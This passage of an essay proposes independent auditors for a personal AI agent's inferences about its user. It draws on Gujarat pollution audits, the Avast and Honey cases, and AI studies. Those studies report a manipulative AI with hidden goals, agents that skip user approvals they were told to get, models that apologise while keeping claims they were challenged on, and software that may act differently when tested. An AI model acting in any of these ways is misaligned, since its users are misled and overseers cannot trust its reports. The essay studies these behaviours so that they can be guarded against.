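The last two rows show how the auditors cheated by reporting figures between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but high enough to look real. The new system greatly reduced this cheating but did not end it.

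Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the drop in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This estimate depends partly on a few plants under the ordinary system that had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the overall effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants up to one and a half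 times over.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, auditors would have taken the higher fee without doing better audits. With checks alone, auditors who wanted plants to hire them again would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

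### What carries over when the user pays

The vendor can't fire Mara's auditor for an unwelcome report, a protection that the Gujarat reform had to create. (The auditors that developers must hire under the new Illinois law are closer to Gujarat's ordinary system.) Assigning her an auditor at random would therefore achieve less than it did in Gujarat, but it might still help, because users can also choose lenient auditors. Mara may prefer an auditor that flatters her to one that points out that she has ignored every job alert since May.

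The repeated audits are the most useful part of the reform for her, because if her auditor reports nothing, she can't tell whether it read the file. Independent testers could repeat a random 20% of audits for customers who agreed to it. If a maker's auditor had skipped the work for 20 of those customers, there would be only about a 1% chance that none of those 20 audits was repeated (0.8^20). The makers could also put part of their fees into a pool and get it back according to how well they did.

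But nobody can measure what Mara would want on reflection the way the colleges could take a reading from the same chimney. So the testers would have to score only the parts of an audit that they can verify.

The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to personal AI agents. Plants polluted less because the regulator could cut off their electricity, whereas Mara can only complain, correct the agent or leave. Her vendor would have more reason to improve the agent if many customers' auditors sent their findings, without the private details, to a regulator or a newspaper.

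### Protective software that served other customers

Products that people install to protect themselves have often had a second source of income, and it hasn't always been visible.

In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Avast, which makes antivirus software, of selling its users' browsing histories after promising to protect those users from tracking. According to the complaint, Avast's browser extensions and antivirus programs collected the histories, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold them to more than 100 companies from 2014 to 2020, including advertisers and data brokers. The records could show every site a browser had visited, with exact times and a unique identifier. Avast claimed to have removed identifying information, but the FTC said some of Jumpshot's products were designed to let buyers track specific users. It also said one contract allowed Omnicom, an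 advertising group, to match the histories with data brokers' records on individuals.

Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. The FTC's final order bans it from selling browsing data from its own products for advertising and requires it to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot. Avast strongly disagrees with the allegations and points out that it closed Jumpshot voluntarily in January 2020. Li (2026), a lawyer for Avast's parent company, Gen Digital, has since certified that Avast runs the privacy programme mandated by the order.

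The FTC sent 103,152 settlement payments, averaging about $148, to people who had paid for Avast's antivirus software. Paying for a subscription therefore wouldn't guarantee that Mara's auditor worked only for her.

Adblock Plus, a browser extension that hides advertisements, has been much more open about its second income. Since 2011 its owner, the German company Eyeo, has let through ads that meet its "Acceptable Ads" rules on size, position and labelling. It charges the largest beneficiaries a fee, usually 30% of the extra revenue they earn. Eyeo tells critics that the rules are the same for everybody, that about 90% of participants pay nothing, and that users can switch the exemptions off. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a challenge by the publisher Axel Springer and ruled that the business was lawful.

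An auditor's maker could copy this by publishing a list of "acceptable inferences" that its product won't challenge, and charging vendors to assess whether their inferences qualify. Mara might welcome the list, because it would spare her reports about window seats. But the maker would then earn more by exempting more inferences, and if the list were on by default, few users would turn it off.

### Honey

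Honey is a free browser extension that looks for discount codes when people shop online. PayPal bought it in 2020 for about $4 billion. Honey earns commissions from shops, as do many bloggers and YouTubers. They post links containing a code that identifies them, and the shop pays them if someone follows a link and buys something. A group of these creators sued PayPal, alleging that Honey replaced their codes with its own at checkout and took the commission.

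PayPal says that Honey follows industry practice, under which the last link a shopper uses earns the commission. In November 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' complaint because they hadn't shown that their contracts with the shops entitled them to the money (Bloomberg Government, *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit*, 2025). They filed a new version, and on 22 June 2026 she let it go ahead, which means only that the claims are plausible enough to pursue (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, 2026). Levine's *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (2025), last updated in late July 2026, lists the case as pending with no settlement.

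Shoppers have also sued, and their complaint is closer to Mara's worry. The plaintiffs in one case say Honey promised to find the best codes but favoured codes from its partner shops, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *If You Don’t Keep Good Records* (2026). PayPal tried to move that dispute to private arbitration and largely failed, mostly because it couldn't show that users had agreed to the terms.

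PayPal has done better against a group of British users. On 15 June 2026 a different judge dismissed their claim about the "best" discounts for the third time, which was the fourth win for PayPal's lawyers, according to The Recorder (2026). The users have appealed (MediaPost, *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit*, 2026).

Creators have also sued the bank Capital One over a shopping extension similar to Honey. Capital One argued that the creators hadn't been harmed, but in December 2025 it agreed to pay about $4 million and change its practices for at least two years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Virginia district court grants preliminary approval for settlement in influencer lawsuit* (2026).

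Another allegation about Honey involves commission networks' "stand-down" rules, which tell extensions to leave another site's commission alone. The CyberSec Guru reports a claim that Honey could follow these rules selectively when the browser seemed to belong to an auditor or tester. The claim is disputed, and no court has ruled on it. Whether or not Honey did this, the maker of an AI auditor could build one that checks files about obviously invented people much more thoroughly than it checks Mara's. Testers would therefore need realistic files and accounts that look like anyone else's.

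### Profit from false alarms

In the Avast case and the disputed Honey cases, the harm came from what the software didn't tell its users. A supplier can also profit by raising false alarms. The companies Restoro and Reimage sold computer repairs through pop-up advertisements that falsely warned people about viruses and other faults. More than 700,000 Americans were deceived, many of them older, and the FTC is returning $25.5 million to customers, according to APH Networks' *Refunds Headed to Users Who Fell for Fake Antivirus, Computer Repair Scams*.

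If Mara thinks her auditor is worth $10 only in months when it finds a problem, its maker has a financial incentive to make sure it finds one. A false finding would be harder to disprove than a fake repair seller's claim that a computer has a virus, because a technician can show that the computer has no virus, but nobody can show that an agent has understood Mara.

When the auditor challenges an inference, it should link to its evidence for the challenge and state how much harm the inference could do if it were wrong. Testers can also count false alarms by including files in which the agent made no serious mistakes.

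### Six possible suppliers

The next table compares who might supply Mara's auditor. It describes incentives, and a supplier with bad ones may still behave well.

| Supplier | Who pays | Gain from silence | Gain from false alarms | Whose model it runs on | If someone buys it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival vendor | Mara, or the customers of the rival's own agent | A truce, if each vendor audits the other's agent | Mara may switch agents | Its own | The new owner could be her own vendor |
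| Subscription firm | Mara | Lower running costs, or favours from vendors | Customers renew | Usually a large vendor's | The buyer may get her file and change the terms |
| Non-profit | Donors | It keeps donors who have ties to vendors | Publicity | A vendor's or an open one | It has no shares to sell, but it may transfer its work |
| User cooperative | Its members | Lower costs | Members see a use for their fees | A vendor's or an open one | The members decide |
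| Public body | Taxpayers | It avoids a quarrel with a large company | A case for a bigger budget | A contractor's, or a public one | A new government can close or redirect it |
| Open model at home | Mara, for the computer and power | None | None | One that a developer has released | Her copy keeps working, but updates may stop |

A rival vendor would have the most reason to look for mistakes in Mara's agent. It already has strong models, and every mistake it finds would help it sell its own agent. That incentive also makes it a poor judge of close cases. The rival would also learn exactly what her current agent knows about her, the knowledge that makes it hard for her to switch. She could still use its challenges as leads if she read the evidence herself.

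A firm that sells the auditor by subscription depends directly on the user for revenue, which is its main attraction. Its weakness is that the auditor may run on a model that a vendor owns and can withdraw. Open models reduce this risk but don't remove it. In 2025, the leading open models came from Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Kapoor and colleagues expected licences to forbid agents that drew revenue away from the platforms. An auditor for Meta's Muse could easily end up running on a model from Meta.

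Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public models as an alternative. Few people would want a government office to read their agent's notes about them, so a public body could supply the model and leave the reading to someone else.

A cooperative seems to have the best incentives of the organisations in the table, because its members pay for the auditor, own it and depend on it. But it may struggle to raise money. Members will also disagree about how cautious the auditor should be, and Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, asks whose tolerance for risk should prevail when a group shares such a tool. Individual settings would solve part of this, but members would still have to agree on anything they did together, such as how hard to press a vendor for access.

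If Mara runs an open model at home, nobody earns money from her audit once she has downloaded the model. But somebody still has to write the program that fetches her files and instructs the model, and volunteers who maintain such programs sometimes stop.

### When the auditor's maker is sold

A company's good incentives can disappear when its owner changes. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to buy small agent developers or, if they can't, to undercut them. An earlier example is Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company that Avast bought and turned into the business that sold browsing histories.

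AI vendors have also been absorbing firms that test AI. In April 2025 OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, a startup that made tools for evaluating AI products, and in August Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which sold similar tools. Both startups wound down their products. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and said that the open-source version would continue. These firms served businesses that build with AI, and nothing suggests that the vendors wanted to silence them. But if the vendor of Mara's agent made a similar deal with the firm behind her auditor, she could lose the auditor and the vendor could acquire its file of objections to the agent, even if no one meant her harm.

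She can protect herself a little in advance. Her contract could require the maker to delete her file before any sale unless she agrees to the transfer. It could also let her take her corrections to another auditor. The maker could also publish its program under an open licence so that others could continue developing it.

### A second copy of Mara's secrets

The auditor needs much the same material as the agent. To challenge the agent's claim that Mara "puts family before career", it has to read what she said about her father in March. If different companies run the agent and the auditor, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 3.96%, almost double. The auditor may also be the more attractive target, because it may hold old calendars and messages to friends that the agent never saw, along with a list of the ways her agent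 is easily misled.

Courts may not help Mara much if the auditor collects more than it needs. The British users of Honey also claimed that it had invaded their privacy by tracking their browsing. National Law Review's *Honey, Where's the Harm?* explains that the judge thought it mattered that people had downloaded Honey for the "express purpose" of monitoring their shopping, which made the tracking look like ordinary commercial behaviour. Mara would be installing her auditor for the express purpose of having it read about her private life. Her case would be stronger in one respect, since the Honey users hadn't specified what it collected or why that information was sensitive.

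Freiberger faces the same difficulty with a tool for handling cookie banners and other consent requests. His Privacy Guardian Agent, a short, untested proposal, would answer routine requests using a profile of the user and refer uncertain or risky ones to the person. He notes the irony that it would have to collect sensitive information to protect it, and he warns that "vendor incentives" could capture the agent. To guard against capture, he would let users review the agent's reasons. To protect the data, he would keep the profile on the user's own device, process data there or after sensitive details are removed, and have the agent store only general patterns of preference, not a detailed history.

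The last of these rules would suit a consent tool better than an auditor. A general pattern such as "prefers to stay near family" is the kind of claim that went wrong in Mara's case, and the auditor can't check it without the dated messages it was based on. A better rule might be to store references instead of copies. Mara's mail would stay in her mailbox, and the auditor would open messages when needed and keep only a note of where to find each one.

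Removing sensitive details before sending data to a larger model has a similar drawback. A program can replace her father's name with "Person A" with little loss of useful information. If it also removes the illness, the city and the dates, the larger model can't detect that circumstances changed between March and June.

### Processing at home, and what it costs in ability

If the whole auditor runs on Mara's computer, no second company gets her secrets, but she has to use a weaker model. A model's parameters, the numbers it consists of, must fit in the computer's memory. With common compression methods, each parameter takes about half a byte, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs around 4 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs 35. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold only the smaller one, and vendors' best models are probably much larger than either.

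How much this matters depends on the task. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran suggest that a much weaker checker does badly when it has to outwit its opponent. But a small model can still search Mara's messages, and checking their dates needs no model. The small model is likely to fall short when it has to judge what the messages show about her wishes. A reasonable compromise is to do the searching at home and let Mara decide, case by case, whether to send a few passages to a larger model. She would then expose only those passages instead of five years of email.

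### What an audit would cost to run

Developers pay for a language model by the token, and the tokens it writes cost more than the tokens it reads. In 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude Sonnet 4. Prices change often, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Suppose Mara's new mail and chats total 20,000 tokens a day. Her principal model has 60 lines, and the auditor reads 10,000 tokens of evidence for each. It also picks the three most worrying inferences and tests each with 50 requests to a disposable copy of the agent, as in the audit described earlier. For each request, the copy reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500, and Mara pays for the copy at the same rates.

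| Monthly task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read new mail and chats | 600,000 | almost none | $1.80 |
| Check 60 lines and write the report | 600,000 | 100,000 | $3.30 |
| Test three inferences | 3,000,000 | 75,000 | $10.13 |
| Total | 4,200,000 | 175,000 | $15.23 |

Reading a year of old mail at the start would add a one-time charge of about $22. At five times these prices, the monthly total would be about $76, which few people would pay. On a home computer that reads 300 tokens a second and writes 20, the first two tasks would take about two and a half hours a month and cost her only electricity.

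The tests make up two thirds of the bill, and their cost rises quickly as the effect they measure gets smaller. Testing a single inference for a five-point difference in refusal rates would take about 3,000 requests and cost about $200. Staff, customer support and independent testing would cost extra.

An auditor's maker that wants to save money will cut the tests first, and Mara would have trouble noticing. Plants in Gujarat, for example, could buy an audit for less than the measurements cost because auditors didn't always take them. If someone offers Mara an auditor for free or for $2 a month, she should ask which tests it runs and who else pays for them.

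## Who decides when the two systems disagree about the person

Suppose the auditor reports that Mara's agent declined an interview because of three conversations in March. The agent defends the decision by replying that her father is no better and that she would have regretted going. Someone now has to decide what the agent's model of her should contain, and what the agent should do when the next invitation arrives.

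### What could settle a dispute

The answer depends on which layer of the principal model the dispute concerns.

| Layer | What the two systems might dispute | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated facts | Whether Mara said she can't travel in June | The transcript |
| Inferred traits | Whether she puts family before career | Her behaviour over a longer period, together with her own account |
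| Latent user representation | Whether the model treats her as someone who can't travel | Paired requests show what the model assumes, and Mara knows whether it is true |
| Predicted reflective wish | Whether she would turn the interview down after thinking it over | Nothing she can produce on the day |

If the two systems disagree about what Mara said, both can look it up. Most disputes about what she wants at the moment end almost as quickly, because she can tell them. If the agent has recorded that she prefers aisle seats and she asks for a window seat, her request settles the dispute. She might be joking or have misread the options, or somebody else might be using her phone, but asking her to confirm usually clears that up.

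Mara's own account counts for less when the disagreement is about her traits. She might say that her career comes first, but if a year of calendar entries shows her cancelling every work trip, her word alone doesn't settle the question. The agent rarely needs to settle it, though, because it uses the trait only to predict a choice, and it can ask her about the choice directly.

### "You would agree on reflection"

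If Mara says "I wanted that interview", the agent can reply that she would agree with the agent on reflection. It can give the same reply to every later objection, so nothing she says can count against it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about this kind of argument in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Someone who claims to know what another person's "real" self wants can ignore what that person says and still claim to be serving them.

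The agent's claim still has some merit. People do change their minds when they learn more or sleep on a decision, and Mara might be glad to have an agent that takes this into account. The only problem is that the agent hasn't said what would change her mind.

If the agent thinks Mara has overlooked something, it could be required to name it so that she can test the claim. For example, it might point out that the interview falls on the day of her father's scan. Mara then thinks about it overnight. If she changes her mind, the agent was right. If she doesn't, the agent needs a new consideration and should not repeat the old one. The auditor can record each prediction beforehand so that the agent can't change its reasons afterwards. If the agent has predicted ten changes of mind and Mara has changed it only once, she has good grounds for ignoring the eleventh prediction.

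This won't resolve everything, because some questions take a person a year to think through. The employer wants a reply by Friday, so the agent needs a rule for how to act until the question is settled.

### Three rules for Friday's deadline

One rule is to follow what the person says now. If Mara says she wants the interview, the agent accepts it, whatever it predicts about her later self. This keeps her in charge and requires no theory of what she would want. But if the invitation had arrived in March, she might have said no, and the agent would have sent the same refusal with her approval. The rule also needs a limit. Mara may have told the agent last year never to let her resign by email late at night. What she says now should override the agent's guess about her, but it needn't override an instruction she deliberately gave for exactly this situation.

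Another rule is that the agent must ask the user and wait for an answer before it acts on a predicted wish. In Mara's case, one question would have caught the mistake. But an unanswered invitation eventually becomes a refusal. The agent can sometimes get more time by asking the employer whether a reply on Monday would be acceptable.

The last rule is to take the more cautious action, which usually means the one that is easier to undo. Mara can cancel an interview that she has accepted, but she may not get back one that she has declined. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that she would want to decline, *D* the cost of declining wrongly and *A* the cost of accepting wrongly. Declining is the better bet only if

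p > D / (D + A).

If losing an interview Mara wanted would be 20 times as bad as having to cancel one she didn't want, *p* has to exceed 20/21, or about 95%, before the agent should decline. An agent that is 80% sure she doesn't want the interview should accept, because accepting has an expected loss of 0.8 (in units of *A*) and declining has one of 4. If the burden of answering a question is less than 0.8, asking her is better than either.

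Somebody has to decide how bad each mistake would be, and "cautious" can mean different things. A vendor might think it cautious never to commit its users to anything, which would mean declining. If her father couldn't be left alone for a day, going might be the risky action.

The rules work better in sequence than as alternatives. Before doing anything hard to undo, the agent asks Mara. Her answer decides the matter, once she has seen whatever the agent thinks she has overlooked. If she doesn't answer in time, the agent takes the action she can most easily reverse, judged by ratings she has set herself. The auditor never decides what she wants. At most, it might be allowed to hold a disputed message for a day, and even that would be dangerous if the message were due that afternoon.

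### Agents that don't ask

All of this assumes that an agent will ask when its instructions require it. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests that assumption. A simulated user asks an agent to book something, such as a flight or a table, through a simulated website. The agent has the user's standing instructions, a dated log of their preferences and a file of personal details. Liu labelled every question an agent could ask as necessary or unnecessary. A question is necessary if the user's preference is open, if the service needs a detail that the user wants to approve, or if the price is above a limit. The agent succeeds if it books the right thing, shares nothing unnecessary, gets the required approvals and reports honestly.

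Liu wrote simple rule-based agents for comparison. One that asked exactly the necessary questions succeeded every time. One that asked before every step also succeeded every time, but it asked the user 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. One that never asked succeeded 51% of the time.

The 17 open-weight language models ranged from 2% to 82%. The more successful ones asked fewer unnecessary questions, with a correlation of −0.67, so a tiresome agent isn't necessarily a careful one. (Part of this comes from very small models that got stuck repeating the same question.)

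The most important result for Mara is that the models asked before booking in only 46% of the tasks where the log listed a preference as undecided and included an instruction to ask. The model with the best overall score asked in 42%. When Liu added an instruction to ask when unsure, two models' success rates rose by 3 and 4 points, which could have been chance.

A flat prohibition worked much better. In another set of tasks, the user wanted to cancel a subscription and the website offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers beforehand, the agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, they accepted 168, and three models accounted for nearly all of these.

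The percentages come from open models and invented users who always answer correctly and never get tired, so they may not apply to Mara's agent. Still, she would be unwise to rely on the agent to consult her. A short program could hold every outgoing refusal until she approves it. She could also tell the agent "never decline an interview for me", which is the sort of instruction that agents seem to follow.

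### How people decide with an adviser beside them

If Mara's answer settles the disagreement, it matters how well people judge when one AI tells them something and another objects. The closest experiment is in *LLM Wardens*, where private warnings cut a manipulative AI's success rate by 35 percentage points. Each of 120 people recruited online made four decisions while talking with an AI. In two of these, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal and tried to steer the participant towards a worse choice. In the other two it helped honestly. Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings, but couldn't block anything or see the first AI's reasoning. The manipulator ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

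| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Fall in its success rate with a warden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (could be chance) |
| Setting up a website | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
| Business pitch | The riskier plan | 38 points |
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |

Some participants with a warden still made the choice the manipulator wanted. They might have made it anyway, but the experiment can't show whether they would have, since nobody made these decisions without an AI.

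The warden also did some harm. When the first AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden repeatedly mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it reinforced some participants' existing inclination to avoid the worst outcome by treating honest advice about average returns as possible manipulation. Participants still rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

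Whether a warden helps on balance therefore depends on how often the first AI is manipulative. If a share *s* of conversations are manipulative, the warden prevents more wrong decisions than it causes only when 35.0*s* is greater than 8.6(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above about 20%. The threshold for doing more good than harm is probably lower, because the wrong decisions it caused seem to have been less serious than those it prevented. In the website task, for example, participants who heeded a false alarm usually offered the honest AI a narrower set of files. But few people would keep an agent that tried to manipulate them in one conversation out of five, so a warden that comments on everything could easily leave its user worse off.

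The researchers also ran 16,212 conversations with language models in place of the human participants. The manipulator succeeded in 34.7% of cases with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. The small gap between the weak and strong wardens is encouraging for users who want to run an auditor at home. In a smaller comparison, warnings that explained what was wrong reduced the manipulator's success rate by 23 percentage points more than warnings that only said there was a risk. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people do.

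We can learn less about the interview from the experiment, because the researchers had chosen the better answer to each decision in advance and the warden was looking for pressure in a conversation. Mara's agent never pressed her or even talked to her about the invitation.

### Second opinions

Most disputes between an agent and its auditor will arise because the two systems interpret the same evidence differently, not because of manipulation. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied that situation in *Does More Advice Help?*, using three experiments with 1,280 people in total. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They saw an AI's verdict, and some also saw a second opinion.

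When the second opinion always appeared, people followed the AI less often when it was wrong but rejected it more often when it was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy didn't clearly improve. People took longer over each decision, and in the first experiment they felt more confident in their correct decisions. In the second experiment, it made no difference whether the researchers said the opinion came from a person or another AI.

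Lu and colleagues think second opinions helped so little because they often disagreed with the AI when it was right. An auditor's false challenges would likewise make it less helpful to Mara.

In the third experiment, participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than comparable people who never saw one, without rejecting more of its right ones. That held only when the second opinion agreed with the AI fairly often. This suggests that Mara should see most of the auditor's challenges only when she asks for them. But she can't ask about a refusal she doesn't know about, so the auditor would still have to interrupt her about decisions like the interview.

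A question about a film review also has a right answer that has nothing to do with the reader. People might do better when the question is about themselves.

### How reliable people are about their own choices

A well-known 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues gives reason to doubt this. People looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still missed 70% when asked afterwards. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*, and *Memory impairment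 is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists later demonstrations with consumer products, moral judgements and reports of symptoms.

If people can't tell their own choice from its opposite, Mara's testimony looks like a poor way to settle a disagreement between the two systems. An agent could tell her that she had decided to stay near her father when she had decided the opposite, and she might explain why she chose to stay.

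Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, think people aren't nearly so blind. They repeated the experiment on a computer with 64 people, swapping eight of 30 choices, and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything. When the researchers questioned participants afterwards, they found that people had often noticed swaps and kept quiet. Pupils might widen without the person being aware of a mismatch, so the pupil evidence is weaker than Grassi and colleagues suggest. But people would plausibly rather invent a reason than accuse an experimenter of cheating. Swaps were also easier to spot when the two pictures differed more in beauty, so people may be more likely to notice a swap between going to an interview and staying at home, which differ a good deal.

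Whether Mara fails to notice a false statement about herself or notices it and lets it pass, her silence doesn't mean she agrees. The auditor shouldn't record an inference as confirmed just because she scrolled past it. It should ask her what she chose before showing her what the agent has recorded.

Letting someone who knows Mara decide wouldn't be an obvious improvement. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the relatives or friends who would decide for them predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no better when the patient had picked the person, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. Doctors turn to relatives when the patient can't speak, but Mara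 can, so her sister's view is more useful as a reason to ask her again than as a substitute for her answer.

### What people object to in inferences about themselves

Mara may also object to an inference that is accurate. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, draws inferences about them, and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Each picked about six that stood out, and the tool added those it classified as most sensitive.

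The participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and 7% as neither accurate nor inaccurate. They were more curious than upset, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. (These were the tool's inferences rather than ChatGPT's own, and the participants were mostly young Americans who knew AI well.)

Many of the complaints about accuracy would fit Mara's agent. One participant objected that the tool had treated a single request as a habit. Another had asked for ideas for a class on acting for business, and the tool inferred a personal interest in acting. People had typed these requests for a particular purpose and didn't think of them as descriptions of themselves.

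Other complaints had nothing to do with accuracy. Participants thought 166 inferences were accurate, but considered 23 of those not worth the system knowing. They were least comfortable sharing inferences about their relationships, which would include any about Mara's father. They also disliked the idea of outside software acting on the inferences, rating their comfort with it at 2.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the AI company using them to improve its conversations.

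A challenge that offers only "right" and "wrong" would therefore miss much of what people want to say. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users correct an inference, restrict its use, or let it expire. Mara might let "puts family before career" expire, since it was true in March. She might mark a painful but accurate line about her father's illness "true, but don't act on it". The participants relied on the links to their messages to make these decisions, which is another reason to include such links in every challenge.

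### What the agent does with a correction

Once Mara has decided, the agent has to change, and how politely it responds is a poor guide to whether it has. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions, then challenged the answers with replies ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false." A language model classified the 32,340 responses.

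The models were agreeable in 85% of replies, for example by saying that the user had a point, but they kept their original claim in 65%. They apologised in about a third, and 59% of those apologies came with an unchanged claim. So an agent might well apologise to Mara for misunderstanding her and go on ranking her father above any job.

Models are often right to keep a claim when challenged. About 96% of their factual answers had been correct before the challenges, which contained no new evidence. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Mara could have trouble with either, because an agent that rarely abandons a claim ignores sound challenges, and one that does so easily discards good inferences whenever the auditor makes a mistake.

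When a question asked for advice, models were 9.4 points more likely to keep their recommendation after a challenge to the evidence than after the average challenge. This is a little worrying, because an auditor would mostly challenge evidence. But the study's challengers only asserted that the evidence was bad, whereas an auditor could point to an email about a cousin. Alnasser and colleagues also tested general questions on subjects such as health and history rather than claims about the user, and a model might defer more readily on claims about the user.

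The safest way to verify a correction is to test the agent and ignore its own account of the change. The auditor can compare the memory file before and after the correction, and resend the old invitation to a disposable copy of the agent.

A vendor could also make corrections binding. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, did this in Tempo, a research system that infers people's long-term goals from screenshots of their computers. When a user rewrites a goal, Tempo marks the new wording as the user's own. The language model receives it as a constraint on every later inference, and ordinary code blocks any attempt to relabel, merge or delete it. Such a lock would stop Mara's agent from restoring the old line after rereading the March conversations. But it would also preserve a correction she made in a bad month, so it should come with a date on which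 the agent asks her again.

### Thirty-two challenges

Users will have to spend time reading challenges, and some will be mistaken. Suppose Mara's principal model contains 200 inferences, of which 20 are wrong. Her auditor catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly challenges 10% of the correct ones. It therefore raises 32 challenges, of which 14 are right and 18 are mistaken, and it misses six errors. If each challenge takes three minutes to read, Mara spends 96 minutes reading them.

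The benefit depends on how well she judges the challenges. If she is right about 80% of them, sound and unsound alike, she corrects 11.2 wrong inferences on average and introduces 3.6 by overruling inferences that were right. That leaves 12.4 wrong inferences instead of 20. If she decided by coin toss, she would average 22. To end up with fewer than 20, she has to be right more than 18/32 of the time, or about 56%.

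The rate of false alarms affects both her time and the result.

| Correct inferences wrongly challenged | Challenges | Share that are sound | Wrong inferences left, if Mara judges 80% correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 23 | 61% | 10.6 |
| 10% | 32 | 44% | 12.4 |
| 20% | 50 | 28% | 16.0 |

Later audits can produce a smaller share of sound challenges. Suppose Mara judged every challenge correctly in the first audit, leaving six wrong inferences. If the auditor starts afresh with the same rates, it will catch about four of them and object to about 19 correct inferences, so only 18% of its challenges will be sound. She could reasonably conclude that the auditor has got worse, though it is as good as before. Giving it a list of the challenges she has already rejected would prevent most of these mistaken objections.

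Mara can save more time by changing when the challenges arrive. Most wrong inferences do no harm until the agent acts on them. The auditor could wait to challenge "puts family before career" until an invitation comes in, and never mention window seats. If one inference in ten could lead to something hard to undo, she would read roughly three challenges instead of 32. Each would also concern a real decision, which is easier to think about than a general question about her priorities.

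### Whether the auditor changes what she wants

If an auditor keeps asking Mara whether she really puts her father first, the repetition alone may change her answer. She might come to see herself as neglecting her career.

Some evidence suggests this could happen. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes earlier studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. Mara's answer to a challenge is also a choice, and her preferences may shift to match it. The warden in the investment task similarly strengthened some users' existing wish to avoid the worst outcome.

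Fourteen people let Tempo, an AI system, watch their computers for a week and then reviewed the goals it had inferred. Most recognised themselves, and they rated 80% of the goals as accurate. But several accepted goals without checking the evidence because they found something the system had told them validating. Sapkota and colleagues compare this to the Barnum effect, in which people take a vague personality description as uniquely their own. One participant said that a version of the system had described them in words they would never have used but should consider using in future. That might be self-discovery or flattery, and the participant would find it difficult to tell which.

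Being watched also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp. An auditor that learned from that week would have overestimated how diligent they had been the week before.

Influence of this kind isn't always bad. A friend who asks whether Mara has thought about her own career also influences her, and she might be grateful. But an AI system can ask thousands of people the same question in the same words, and its maker may earn more when they answer yes.

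Several precautions would help. The auditor can ask Mara what she wants before it shows her either system's view. It can present the evidence on both sides, including the weekend away she cancelled, and vary which side comes first. It can also let her answer "I don't know" and leave the matter open. One of Tempo's participants, faced with a goal that seemed wrong, said "I don't really know what the goal is myself" and wanted a few alternatives to choose from. Such suggestions are useful, but they can easily shape a person's answer, so the auditor should wait until Mara has tried to answer and then offer several that point in different directions.

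Independent testers could measure how much influence is left. They could randomly split consenting customers into two groups, asking one group an open question about a disputed inference before showing them the auditor's challenge, and showing the other group the challenge first. If the two groups gave different answers on average, the challenge would be changing people's answers. A follow-up a month later would show whether the difference lasted.
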